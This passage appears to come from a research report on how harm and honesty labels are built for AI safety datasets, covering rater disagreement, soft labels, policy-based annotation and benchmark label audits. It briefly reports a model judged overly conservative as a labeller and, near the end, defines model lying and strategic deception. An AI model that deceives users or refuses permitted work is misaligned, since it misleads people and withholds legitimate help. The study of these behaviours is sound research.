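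The label "harmful" overstates the harm if all the raters see moderate harm, and it's a guess about the person's motives if they are all unsure. If the raters are split, the label leaves out the judgments of half of them.

Individual ratings show when raters are split, because the ratings cluster at both ends of the scale. A rating near 50 can reflect either moderate harm or doubt, so researchers also have to ask people how sure they are. The chatbot conversation about "the lynching tree" seems to reflect disagreement more than doubt, since only eight of its 104 raters were unsure.

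### Sentences, body weights and even numbers

Linguists have argued about the same ambiguity for decades. Many theories of grammar treat a sentence as either grammatical or not, yet average acceptability ratings form a continuum, as Juzek and Häussler found when they ordered their sentences from worst to best. But averaging could produce a continuum even if every speaker made only yes-or-no judgments.

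Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, therefore looked at individual ratings. They needed sentences ranging from good to terrible, so they used Google Translate to turn English sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back. People judged how natural the sentences sounded by choosing between two options, choosing among four, or moving a slider. One sentence about hunting averaged 3.69 out of 4 originally, 3.00 after translation through Spanish and 1.18 after translation through Japanese.

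Many of the individual slider ratings of sentences fell in the middle. But people may use the middle of a slider just because it's there. In a 1983 experiment by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, people rated some even numbers as more typically even than others. To check for this, Lau and colleagues had people use sliders to rate 21 numbers from "definitely odd" to "definitely even", and 50 pictures of people from very thin to very fat. Hardly anyone used the middle for the numbers, but the body-weight ratings had roughly the same spread as the sentence ratings.

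This is good evidence that the middle ratings don't come only from averaging or from the slider. It doesn't rule out that they come from doubt, because everybody knows that 4 is even. A better control would have been a two-way property that people are often unsure about, such as whether 221 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 13 × 17, but people might well put it in the middle of a slider because they're unsure.

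Translating a sentence into Japanese and back can also introduce several errors, which could together make some sentences worse than others even if each error is all-or-nothing. Lau and colleagues partly addressed this by testing examples from a syntax textbook, which usually illustrate a single error. Those ratings were graded too, and some of the textbook's "good" sentences scored lower than some of those starred as unacceptable.

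Graded acceptability doesn't prove that grammar itself is graded, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) explains that syntacticians who prefer a two-way grammar attribute the gradience to other influences on how a sentence sounds, such as how hard it is to process, what it means, and the rating task itself. The published two-way labels correlated strongly with average ratings, at 0.78 for examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 0.87 for examples from the textbook.

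These correlations don't show that there are two classes, because the published labels could correlate this well with the ratings even if grammar had no classes. If someone labels the upper half of the items on a purely graded scale "good" and the lower half "bad", the labels will correlate with the scores at about 0.80 if the scores follow a bell curve, and at 0.87 if they are evenly spread. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues used the correlations mainly for a different purpose, to show that the labels predict ratings better than Lau and colleagues' language models do. They also concede that nobody has yet combined a two-way grammar with a theory of processing that predicts the graded ratings.

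Harm could be two-way or graded, depending on how it is defined. Whether a request breaks a particular law is mostly a yes-or-no question, even if the reader is unsure of the answer, while an injury can be more or less severe.

### The case for two labels

Two-way judgments can work well even for a graded property. Lau and colleagues had people judge sentences with two options, four options or a slider, and the average scores for each sentence correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 across the three methods. Averaging many people's yes-or-no answers therefore ranks the sentences in nearly the same order as averaging their ratings.

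Handler, Dillon and O'Connor (2019), in *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression*, relied on correlations like these when they asked people whether shortened news sentences sounded good. They expected people's impressions to be graded but still asked for a yes or a no. They point out that people can interpret the steps of a scale differently, and that yes-or-no questions with clear answers make it easier to screen out careless workers. The answers also suit logistic regression, a standard model for two-way outcomes. The blog post *degrees of grammaticality* (2015) argues that it is surprising how easily and consistently people sort sentences into two piles when so many other factors affect how a sentence sounds.

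*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) gives different reasons for keeping two labels in CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications. Linguists usually design their examples to be clearly good or clearly bad, and the dominant theories make two-way predictions. Fewer than 3% of the examples had an in-between mark. Warstadt and colleagues dropped the sentences marked with one question mark and counted those with two as unacceptable.

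Warstadt and colleagues then had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted CoLA's label for 13% of them. They attribute about two percentage points of this to errors in converting the source documents to text, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. Borderline sentences seem at least as likely a cause. Either way, the original authors' in-between marks can't have covered most of the sentences that other linguists would dispute.

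The strong correlations between two-way and graded judgments also depend on having many raters. If 14 people judge a text, the number who say "yes" is a graded measure that distinguishes a text with nine yeses from one with 14. A dataset lacks this information if it keeps only the majority answer or has only one annotator per text.

### Where each rater draws the line

The threshold model describes how a graded impression becomes a yes-or-no answer. Each rater perceives some amount of severity in a text and calls the text harmful if that severity exceeds a personal cut-off:

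rater j calls text i "harmful" if s(i, j) > c(j)

Here s(i, j) is the severity that rater j perceives in text i, and c(j) is that rater's cut-off. Two raters can perceive the same severity and still give opposite labels because their cut-offs differ. The model represents doubt as random variation in s, which affects labels most for texts near the cut-off.

Suppose group A rates four prompts 2, 4, 5 and 7 for harmfulness, and group B rates the same prompts 1, 3, 4 and 6. Both groups put the prompts in the same order. If a researcher labels every prompt rated 4 or higher as harmful, group A's ratings produce three harmful labels and group B's produce two. The two sets of labels match on three of the four prompts, or 75%. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

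Other cut-offs give anything from chance-level to perfect agreement, with the same ratings:

| Lowest rating that counts as harmful | Harmful according to A | Harmful according to B | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 prompts | 3 prompts | 75% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0 |

Raters can therefore agree about which texts are worse and still have a low kappa for two-way labels. DisaBench's raters, for instance, ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median scores were quite different.

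Subtracting each group's average removes the disagreement in this example, because both groups end up with −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. That correction is right if group B perceives the same harm but uses lower numbers for it. If group B sees less harm in every prompt, the subtraction hides a real difference. The ratings alone can't show which is true, and neither can yes-or-no answers, since a rater who sees little harm and a rater with a high cut-off will both rarely say "harmful".

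In *Judgment Data*, a guide to methods in linguistics, Schütze and Sprouse doubt that all speakers draw the line between "yes" and "no" in the same place. The workers who judged shortened sentences for Handler and colleagues probably drew it in different places. They accepted 40% of the sentences on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points between workers. Some of that spread is chance, because they didn't all judge the same sentences. But when Handler and colleagues adjusted their statistical model for how readily each worker said "yes", its accuracy in predicting individual answers rose from 66.7% to 74.2%.

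If raters differ only in their cut-offs, a strict rater will flag everything a lenient one flags, and more. The two people who labelled requests together with a chatbot's responses came close to this pattern. The BeaverTails crowdworkers fit it less well, because they often disagreed about which of two answers was more harmful, and a difference in cut-offs shouldn't affect a ranking. Many of those answers may have been about equally harmful, but cut-offs seem unlikely to explain all the disagreement about harm.

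### Do groups respond to severity in the same way?

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar model to harm. The model assumes that each rater is more likely to give a high score the more severe an item seems to them, and that the same item can seem more severe to some raters than to others. People of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The paper compares these ratings with two-way labels from experts who followed written guidelines.

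They measured how well each group separated "unsafe" images from "safe" ones overall, and whether each step up the group's scale made an "unsafe" label from the experts more likely. The Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the individual steps, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images the experts considered unsafe didn't rise consistently between ratings of 1 and 3.

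A cut-off between those ratings would put images in different classes even though the experts' labels barely distinguish them. Correcting for strictness wouldn't help, because if a point were added to every rating, images that shared a rating would still share one.

The results depend heavily on the reference. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the experts' labels with the ratings of everyone outside the group in question, groups of Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures. They suggest that the crowd's judgment may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it. That's plausible, and it means a low score is evidence of a mismatch with the reference rather than of poor judgment.

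The measure for individual steps could also give a group a lower score partly because its ratings are more gradual. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the lower ratings always go with "safe" and the upper ones always go with "unsafe", which makes the five-point scale work like a two-point one. If ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead went with a 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% chance of an "unsafe" label, the score would be only 0.83.

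### Dropping the middle or adding a third class

The simplest alternative to cutting a scale in two is to keep only its ends. If a researcher drops the two middle prompts in the example, groups A and B agree perfectly about the other two. But the dataset lacks the prompts for which a safety filter would most need guidance, and it makes harm look more two-way than it is. Similarly, Lau and colleagues point out that judgments of who is tall will look two-way if everyone in a group is either very tall or very short.

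Identifying borderline texts also requires several ratings per text, since results from CoLA suggest that authors have no doubts about most of the cases that others dispute. The average rating isn't enough on its own, because it hides disagreement between confident raters.

A third class, such as "ambiguous" or "controversial", keeps the middle prompts in the dataset. Researchers can train a probe without these prompts, then check where it places them. However, they must now choose two cut-offs instead of one. In the example, the groups agree on every prompt if the middle class covers ratings from 3 to 5, but they still disagree on the second prompt if the class covers only 4 and 5.

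A single rater can report being unsure whether a text is safe, which is evidence that it is "ambiguous", but researchers have to compare ratings to show that it is "controversial". If researchers had set aside only the conversations that most raters were unsure about, they would have kept the one about "the lynching tree" and labelled it "unsafe".

### Soft labels

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, usually the share of raters who called the text harmful. For the "lynching tree" conversation it would be 61 out of 104, or 0.59. Soft labels preserve disagreement and don't require choosing a cut-off for the dataset.

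Soft labels require many raters. Three raters can produce only four values, and even with 25 raters, the margin of error for an evenly split text is about 20 percentage points. Soft labels also depend on who the raters are. Under the threshold model, the label is the share of raters whose cut-off is below the severity they perceive, so a stricter panel will give the same text a higher value.

Soft labels also stop rising once everyone says "harmful", so a phishing email and a plan to release nerve gas could both get a 1. Lau and colleagues saw a similar effect when people rated sentences. More sentences bunched at the top when people had two options than when they had four or a slider.

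Finally, soft labels require a different way to score models, because ordinary accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, describes a related criticism by Niu and Penn that accuracy on two-way acceptability labels ignores the size of the differences between a model's scores.

### Ranked pairs and rating scales

Ranking avoids cut-offs. Groups A and B would agree about which prompt is worse in all six possible pairs. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) tested how reliable such comparisons are for sentences, using 150 pairs from the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample.

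One group rated sentences on a five-point Likert scale and chose the better sentence in random pairs. Another group scored sentences against a reference sentence (magnitude estimation) and chose the better sentence in matched pairs. In both choice tasks, people could also call the sentences equally good.

The researchers used a Thurstone model to turn the choices between random sentences into a score for each sentence. The model assumes that people choose the better of two sentences more often when their scores differ more. It doesn't require every comparison. The 300 sentences make 44,850 possible pairs, and the 135 participants made only 5,400 choices.

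Everyone in these two sets then spent a few minutes spotting differences between flickering pictures, to make them forget their answers, and judged the same sentences again. Langsford and colleagues also gave the tasks to new people. For each of the 150 matched pairs, they checked whether a method showed a statistically significant difference, and whether the result was the same the second time.

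| Method tested by Langsford and colleagues | Pairs with no significant difference | Verdict changed with the same people | Verdict changed with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Magnitude estimation | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for each person's use of numbers | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Random pairs with a Thurstone model | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Matched pairs | 11 | 13 | 15 |

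All of the methods gave fairly stable results. When a verdict changed, it was because a difference was significant on one occasion but not on the other, and no verdict reversed. The adjustment for magnitude estimation works much like the subtraction for groups A and B, except that it also corrects for how widely each person spreads their ratings. It made the results more consistent, particularly between different people, so some of the original inconsistency came from how people use numbers rather than how the sentences sounded to them.

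These figures describe averages over roughly 18 people per sentence. One person's answers may be much less stable.

Matched pairs detected differences best, but they also contradicted the published judgment in 14 of the 150 cases, while no other method did so more than twice. Langsford and colleagues think that most of these cases reflect real but tiny differences. Others may come from seeing the two sentences together. People preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt", probably because leaves usually are green, but the methods that didn't show the sentences side by side favoured "burnt". One striking word could sway an annotator who compares two requests in the same way. Testing several versions of each pair with different words protects against this.

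A Thurstone model can place all the texts on one scale, but somebody still has to choose a cut-off before a filter can use the scale.

The five-point scale was nearly as reliable as the matched pairs, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with those from the Thurstone model, which doesn't use a rating scale. This suggests offering people only five options did little to distort their judgments. If the same is true of harm, a sensible default is to collect five-point ratings from several people and publish every individual rating. Researchers could then derive two-way labels, three-way labels or rankings from the same data, and test whether their results depend on the cut-off. They can't do any of this with a file that contains only one majority label per prompt.

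## Labelling by written rules or by recording disagreement

Even a file with every rating doesn't show which label is correct. Suppose a quarter of raters call the question "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" harmful and the rest call it harmless. Anyone who wants a single label first has to decide what a harm label should represent.

### What would make a label correct?

Many companies use a written policy to decide labels, because they need to treat the same material the same way every time and the right treatment depends on the product. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the acceptability of an image as a relation between the image and the policy in force. A nude photograph in a medical textbook can pass under a policy for medical education and fail under a strict policy for families. Of the 265 images in its test set, 262 pass under some policies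 and fail under others. On this view, the film question is harmful if the policy lists piracy, and an annotator who calls it harmless has made a mistake, whatever they think of copyright law.

Other researchers want to record the spread of judgments. They think people can reasonably disagree about harm and that no annotator's belief should automatically count as right. The correct entry for the film question would then be that 25% of these raters called it harmful. A rater could be wrong only by misunderstanding the question or misreporting their view.

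Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labelling by a written rule "prescriptive" and recording people's own views "descriptive". Prescriptive labels suit training a model to apply one belief consistently, while descriptive labels suit surveying or modelling different beliefs. They don't argue that either is better, but they want dataset creators to choose one, because datasets that do a bit of both serve neither purpose. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset seems to be such a dataset, because its labels reflect neither a rule nor a range of views.

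There may also be no single correct label, because people dispute the concept itself. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some concepts are "essentially contested". People who use such a concept roughly agree on what it is about but keep disagreeing about its proper use, even when they are not confused and have the facts. Art and social justice are common examples. Two critics can know all the facts about a picture and still dispute whether it is a work of art, since calling it one is partly a judgment of its worth.

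Harm looks like this kind of concept. It is evaluative, and it covers injury, lost money, distress and violated rights, which people weigh differently. On this view, the raters of the film question disagree about whether an unpaid download wrongs anybody. A policy that lists piracy takes one side of that dispute, and a vote count shows only how many people are on each side.

All three views can accept the labels of clear cases, such as a nerve gas attack. They disagree when researchers apply a probe or vector built from such cases to requests like the film question.

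### A 300-line definition of harassment

Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda, who wrote *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested how much a detailed rule can improve the consistency of labels. Both work at Cisco AI Defense, a security vendor, so they have a commercial interest in showing that automated labelling works.

Each category of harm has its own document, called a constitution. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long and includes worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Under its definition, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. A language model drafts each constitution, and a person makes the decisions. Models from different companies then label the same conversations. Where they disagree,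 the software looks for the ambiguous passage in the constitution and proposes an amendment, which a person accepts or rejects.

To see how much the definition matters, Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category: four published ones, a paragraph of their own, and the full document. Any two sets of labels differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. The same model did all the labelling, so most of this difference must come from the definitions. Non-violent crime covers everything from copying films to making drugs, and a short definition leaves open which of these count.

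HarmBench sorts its requests into seven named categories, but according to Berlin and Swanda, neither the paper nor the code repository gives criteria for telling them apart. Users have to guess the boundaries from the examples. This is a minor problem for someone who, like Arditi and colleagues, uses HarmBench as one source of generally harmful prompts, but a bigger one for anyone who wants a separate direction for cybercrime or drugs.

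Four people also labelled the conversations using the full documents. Berlin and Swanda compared three of these people with three models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and counted how often each trio failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm:

| Category | Three people not unanimous, per 1,000 | Three models not unanimous, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
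| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap is large only for non-violent crime, where the people split on 118 of the 392 conversations and the models on 33. Most of that gap may come from the document's rule that piracy is a crime. Three of the four annotators didn't flag the question about downloading a film, and Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. If the one annotator who followed the rule was among the three people in the comparison, piracy could account for 100 of the 118 splits. The people would then have split on only 18 of the other 292 conversations, or about 62 per 1,000.

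Berlin and Swanda think that the annotators followed their feeling that piracy isn't really a crime instead of the written rule. But they also found that the annotators tended to file each conversation under one category when several applied, so the annotators may instead have thought that piracy belonged under another heading. Either way, a short reminder might have closed much of the gap. Berlin and Swanda argue that retraining people after every revision costs too much, whereas a model reads the current document each time.

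They then used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, in which harmful material is rare. When the models had only a paragraph of guidance, they disagreed with Opus 4.6 on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. The full documents reduced disagreement most for GPT-5.4 Mini's labels for harassing intent, by a factor of 57, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. The smallest reduction was a factor of about 1.5, for Gemini 3.1 on hateful content.

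Some of the improvement could come from the models flagging fewer conversations. The full documents exclude fiction without a real target, insults aimed at the AI, and other cases that models had flagged under the shorter definitions. If two models each flag one conversation in 1,000 but never the same one, they disagree on only 2 in 1,000. A more informative measure would be how often the models agreed on the conversations that at least one of them had flagged.

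### Intent and content

Berlin and Swanda's documents require two labels per category. "Intent" means someone is trying to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means harmful material appears in the conversation. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the model refuses to write it. Asking for a summary of a forum thread shows no harmful intent, but the summary may repeat abuse aimed at a real person.

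Which label matters depends on who uses the data. The operator of a consumer chatbot may only want to prevent it from showing harmful material. An employer may want to log intent so it can find people who keep trying after the model has refused.

Whether a contrast dataset should label intent or content depends on when researchers record the activations. At the end of a request, the model hasn't answered yet, so a label that describes the answer can't be right for those activations, and a label for the user's intent is better. A probe applied to finished answers needs the content label. BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair, so a malicious question followed by a refusal counts as safe. A researcher who kept the labels but used only the questions would put that malicious question in the harmless set.

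Intent is hard to label because annotators have to infer it. Even with the full documents, the three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The documents specify how cautiously to flag, but the models interpreted that instruction differently too.

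### One policy applied to several benchmarks

Labels can also conflict because different datasets attach them to different things. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels in several public benchmarks against the same two policies, one from OpenAI and one from the industry group MLCommons. One language model argues from the policies that a reply is unsafe, another defends the reply, and a third gives a verdict. When the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers flipped the label only if all three agreed with the verdict.

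They flipped 14.67% of the labels in their sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. XSTest seems to have needed hardly any changes, since every method's accuracy on it was the same before and after. Much of the conflict comes from what each label originally described:

| Benchmark | What the original label describes | Why one safe-or-unsafe policy label can differ |
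|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A question and its answer together | Its 14 categories of harm include broad ones, such as controversial topics |
| ToxicChat | Whether a message is toxic or tries to trick the chatbot | The chatbot's reply may be a refusal, or empty |
| HarmBench | Whether an attack produced a clear instance of the harmful behaviour | A reply can help someone do harm without being a clear instance |
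| WildGuard | The request, the reply and any refusal, separately | Three labels have to become one |
| XSTest | Whether a model should answer the prompt | It rarely does |

ToxicChat is the clearest example of how both labels can be right. An empty reply can't help anyone do harm, so it's safe even if the message before it is toxic. Suleymanov and colleagues accept this and say that a flipped label doesn't mean the original benchmark was wrong. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the same changes as removing "label noise", which would mean that the old labels were errors.

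Some of the BeaverTails labels were probably wrong. Its annotators labelled a factual description of foxglove "unsafe", although it included only the facts that the plant is common in gardens, has medical uses and is toxic in large amounts. Suleymanov and colleagues also attribute the flips in BeaverTails to the difference between a harmful question and a harmful answer, but this explanation doesn't fit very well, because BeaverTails and CourtGuard both treat a refusal of a malicious question as safe. The foxglove label looks more like an overreaction to the word "toxic".

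Other label changes are doubtful. One HarmBench request asked how to find "chop shops", which dismantle stolen cars, in Los Angeles. The published excerpt of the reply suggests contacting the police and the vehicle licensing department, and asking at junkyards and towing companies. HarmBench labelled this reply "safe", and the audit changed the label to "unsafe" because the reply offered actionable guidance. The request may well be malicious, but advice to contact the police wouldn't help a car thief much. If the auditors let the request influence their judgment of the reply, they made the same mistake as some of the DICES raters.

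Some evidence suggests that most of the flips were sensible. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that had no part in the audit, matched 50% of the BeaverTails labels before the changes and 63% afterwards. The audit changed less than 15% of the labels, so Llama Guard must have agreed with nearly all the changes. But Llama Guard's categories follow the MLCommons taxonomy, so it may have agreed only because it applies much the same policy. The audit also covered only cases where CourtGuard and the benchmark disagreed, so it couldn't find labels that both had got wrong.

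### Who decides when the rule is wrong?

A clear rule can still be a bad one. Berlin and Swanda's first document on harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 26 conversations that should have counted as harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Berlin and Swanda blamed the rule for these misses, and a later version missed fewer. But when most of the annotators departed from the rule on piracy, Berlin and Swanda treated the annotators as mistaken.

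Both decisions may be right, but the document can't be the reason, since it contradicted the annotators in both cases. Berlin and Swanda relied on their own view of what each category ought to cover, and they describe doing so as the human's proper job in the process. Whether the labels are correct therefore depends on that view, which readers can't easily examine because Berlin and Swanda haven't published the documents. They say the example conversations in them could be misused.

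Models that agree under a rule can also share a mistake. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets under one list of 15 categories. Three models from different companies labelled every sample. They agreed on 20,133, and people settled the other 12,327. The high number of disputes isn't too alarming, because the models had to agree on the exact categories and not just on "safe" or "unsafe". The bigger risk is in the 20,133 labels that the researchers accepted without a human check. If all three models made the same mistake on a sample, the wrong label went into the benchmark.

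Models also do not always follow the rule they are given. Song and colleagues score models on pairs in which the image stays the same but the policy changes, and a model gets credit only if it handles the change correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100. The images were chosen to be near the boundary of some policy, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a model can give consistent answers because of its own tendencies rather than the policy.

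The labels also depend on which judges are chosen. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui, Chiang and colleagues generated 80,000 prompts that look harmful but should be safe to answer. Three language models voted on whether each prompt really was safe. The researchers had also tried Claude 3 Opus, but left it out because they found it overly conservative and it agreed less often with the other models. Claude may have been too strict, or the others too lenient. The labels were meant to resolve that question, but the researchers had to decide it before the vote, when they chose the panel. They compared the panel's accuracy with that of "experts", meaning the paper's authors and other researchers who know the guidelines thoroughly. That knowledge qualifies them to judge what the guidelines require, but not necessarily what is harmful.

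Song and colleagues built their dataset in a way that makes the contested choice easier to see. Their annotators, three vision-language models, recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, rather than judging whether it was acceptable. They agreed unanimously on 97.5% of about 476,000 entries. A short program then applied each policy to those facts. Anyone who dislikes a policy can rewrite it and recompute the labels without repeating the annotation. Researchers could do the same for text by recording, for instance, whether a request names a private person or asks how to avoid paying for a film.

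If the label depends on a policy as well as a text, a probe given only the text's activations can't learn the label in general, because those activations are the same whichever policy the company adopts. The probe can learn at most one policy, and naming it after that policy would be more accurate than naming it after harm.

### Whose views go into the vector?

Researchers who record everybody's views avoid choosing a rule, but they still need to weight those views to compute a single steering vector. Suppose 75 of 100 raters call a text harmful if it helps someone break the law, and the other 25 if it is disrespectful. Suppose also that the labels of each rater in the first group produce the vector (1, 0), and those of each rater in the second produce (0, 1). Averaging over all 100 raters gives (0.75, 0.25), but recruiting 50 of each would have given (0.5, 0.5). A majority vote among the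 original 100 would always label disrespectful but legal texts harmless, and the vector would be (1, 0).

People's opinions are the same in all three results, but the recruitment and the voting rule weight them differently. Soft labels have the same problem. Researchers can keep a separate vector for each group without losing information, but anyone who wants to steer a model away from "harm" then has to choose one vector or combine them.

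Treating every disagreement as data also preserves mistakes. A descriptive dataset would record the "unsafe" label for foxglove as somebody's view. The annotator may believe that a chatbot should never mention poisons, but the label could equally be a slip. Someone may also call instructions for mixing two cleaning products harmless only because they don't know that the mixture gives off toxic gas.

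Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving raters the missing facts and asking again. Any disagreement that remained would be better evidence that the raters' values differ. This would be expensive, and the choice of facts could push raters towards one answer, so it makes most sense for a small number of disputed texts.

A researcher who accepts that harm is a contested concept can also label narrower properties. Annotators could mark separately whether a request seeks help with a crime, whether a good answer would make an injury more likely, and whether the text insults a group. They would still disagree about some of these labels, but less of the disagreement would be about what "harm" means. The researcher would then have several vectors with narrower names, and would need a separate argument for calling any of them "harmfulness".

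### Inferring the rules that annotators follow

Oesterling and colleagues inferred the DICES raters' rules from the labels alone, without asking the raters for their reasons. GPT-4o first listed the words and phrases in BeaverTails that seemed relevant to safety, and the researchers merged similar ones into a vocabulary of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marked which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average.

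For each annotator, the researchers fitted a simple model that predicts their labels from the concepts. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and flags a text if the total is high enough. The other produces rules of the form "flag the text if it contains A and B, or if it contains C". Both versions treat a text as safe by default and flag it only because of concepts it contains.

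As a test, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label texts first as "Alice", an annotator who considers weapons safe, and then as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The method recovered this difference, since the concepts that only Alice's model used were all about drugs and those that only Bob's used were all about weapons.

Without such instructions, the method predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels that five language models gave to BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. The inferred rules therefore describe only roughly how each annotator labels. The researchers also edited texts to remove the concepts that seemed to have made them unsafe, and the annotators' labels often changed as predicted. But some of the edits were poor and only added a note that the text was fictional.

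The method predicted the original human labels for these answers better, with an accuracy of about 90%. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that these labels may be more consistent than those of individual language models. But the concepts describe what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so the result could also mean that the human labels mostly follow the topic. A harm probe trained on those labels could then do well just by detecting certain topics. Accuracy on a second dataset was only about 76%, perhaps partly because the concepts came from BeaverTails.

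Once the method has identified the DICES raters who judged the wrong message, researchers can correct or drop those labels and keep the ones that reflect a different standard. The method also showed differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature, then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters objected while less educated raters didn't.

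These are single examples, and a rule shows what raters respond to but not why. The college-educated raters might know more about medicine, or they might only have stricter ideas about what a chatbot should discuss. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish differences in values from differences in experience or in assessments of risk.

They also found that most demographic groups had rules for conversations that the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. They propose adding these rules to the majority's, so that the combined policy covers anything that any group finds harmful. But the rules in this method can only count against a text, so adding more makes the policy stricter. A minority that thinks the majority is too quick to see harm has no effect on it. The combined policy would flag the tea, however many people thought it was fine. That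 may be a reasonable choice for a children's product, but it is still a choice to favour the people who see harm.

### Where the comparison with grammar fails

Linguists have good reason to trust speakers' judgments, at least in large numbers, because the speakers of a language determine what belongs to it. If nearly all English speakers came to say "The bear snuffleds", the sentence would be acceptable English, and a linguist who still marked it as unacceptable would be wrong. When speakers of two dialects disagree, both can be right about their own dialect.

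Whether something is harmful doesn't depend on whether raters agree that it is. In 1950, most drivers would probably have seen nothing harmful in advice to fill up with leaded petrol. The lead still damaged children's brains, so a survey of drivers would have produced the wrong label even with a perfect kappa. Majorities can also be wrong when they know the facts, as in the many societies that have openly accepted cruel treatment of a minority.

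Researchers can treat disagreement about harm like a difference of dialect, labelling a request harmful for one community and harmless for another. This works reasonably well for some questions of taste and offence, but badly when the person who would suffer isn't among the raters. A sentence that sounds fine in only one dialect doesn't harm speakers of another, but a message that a rater considers a harmless joke may be part of a campaign against someone who wasn't asked.

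A linguist can establish that a sentence is acceptable in a dialect by asking a thousand of its speakers, but a safety researcher who asks a thousand raters whether a request is harmful learns only what those raters think. To find out whether the raters are right, the researcher may also need to ask a toxicologist, a lawyer or the people whom the answer would affect, and even they may disagree on questions of value.

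## Labelling honesty and dishonesty

People rarely dispute that lying is dishonest, so differences in values should affect honesty labels less than harm labels. Finding out whether a given answer is a lie is much harder. "Dishonest" also covers several things that a dataset needs to distinguish.

Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in a crash, and it has. The answer "no" is false, but a seller who gives it is lying only if he knows about the crash. If the crash happened under the previous owner, a seller who knows about it could also mislead the buyer with a true answer, such as "I've driven it for six years without a scratch".

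Smith and colleagues are mainly worried about strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. The liar and the misleading seller both do this if they want a better price. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) say that a model lies whenever it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anybody. By this definition, a model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one is lying, although it deceives nobody.

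### What people call a lie

In *Prototype Semantics: The English Word lie* (1981), Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested which of these differences matter to English speakers. They proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. They used a short story for each of the eight combinations of elements present or absent. People rated how clearly the speaker in each story had lied on a seven-point scale.

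To rank the elements, Coleman and Kay compared stories that differed in exactly two of them. For example, the speaker might say something true that he believes is false in one story, and something false that he believes is true in the other, with the same intention in both. If people consider the first story more of a lie, belief matters more to them than fact. According to a passage from the paper quoted on hellog (2016), a blog about the history of English, the speaker's belief consistently mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then factual falsity. Statements with only one or two of the elements could still count as lies, and most participants saw a lie even when the statement happened to be true.

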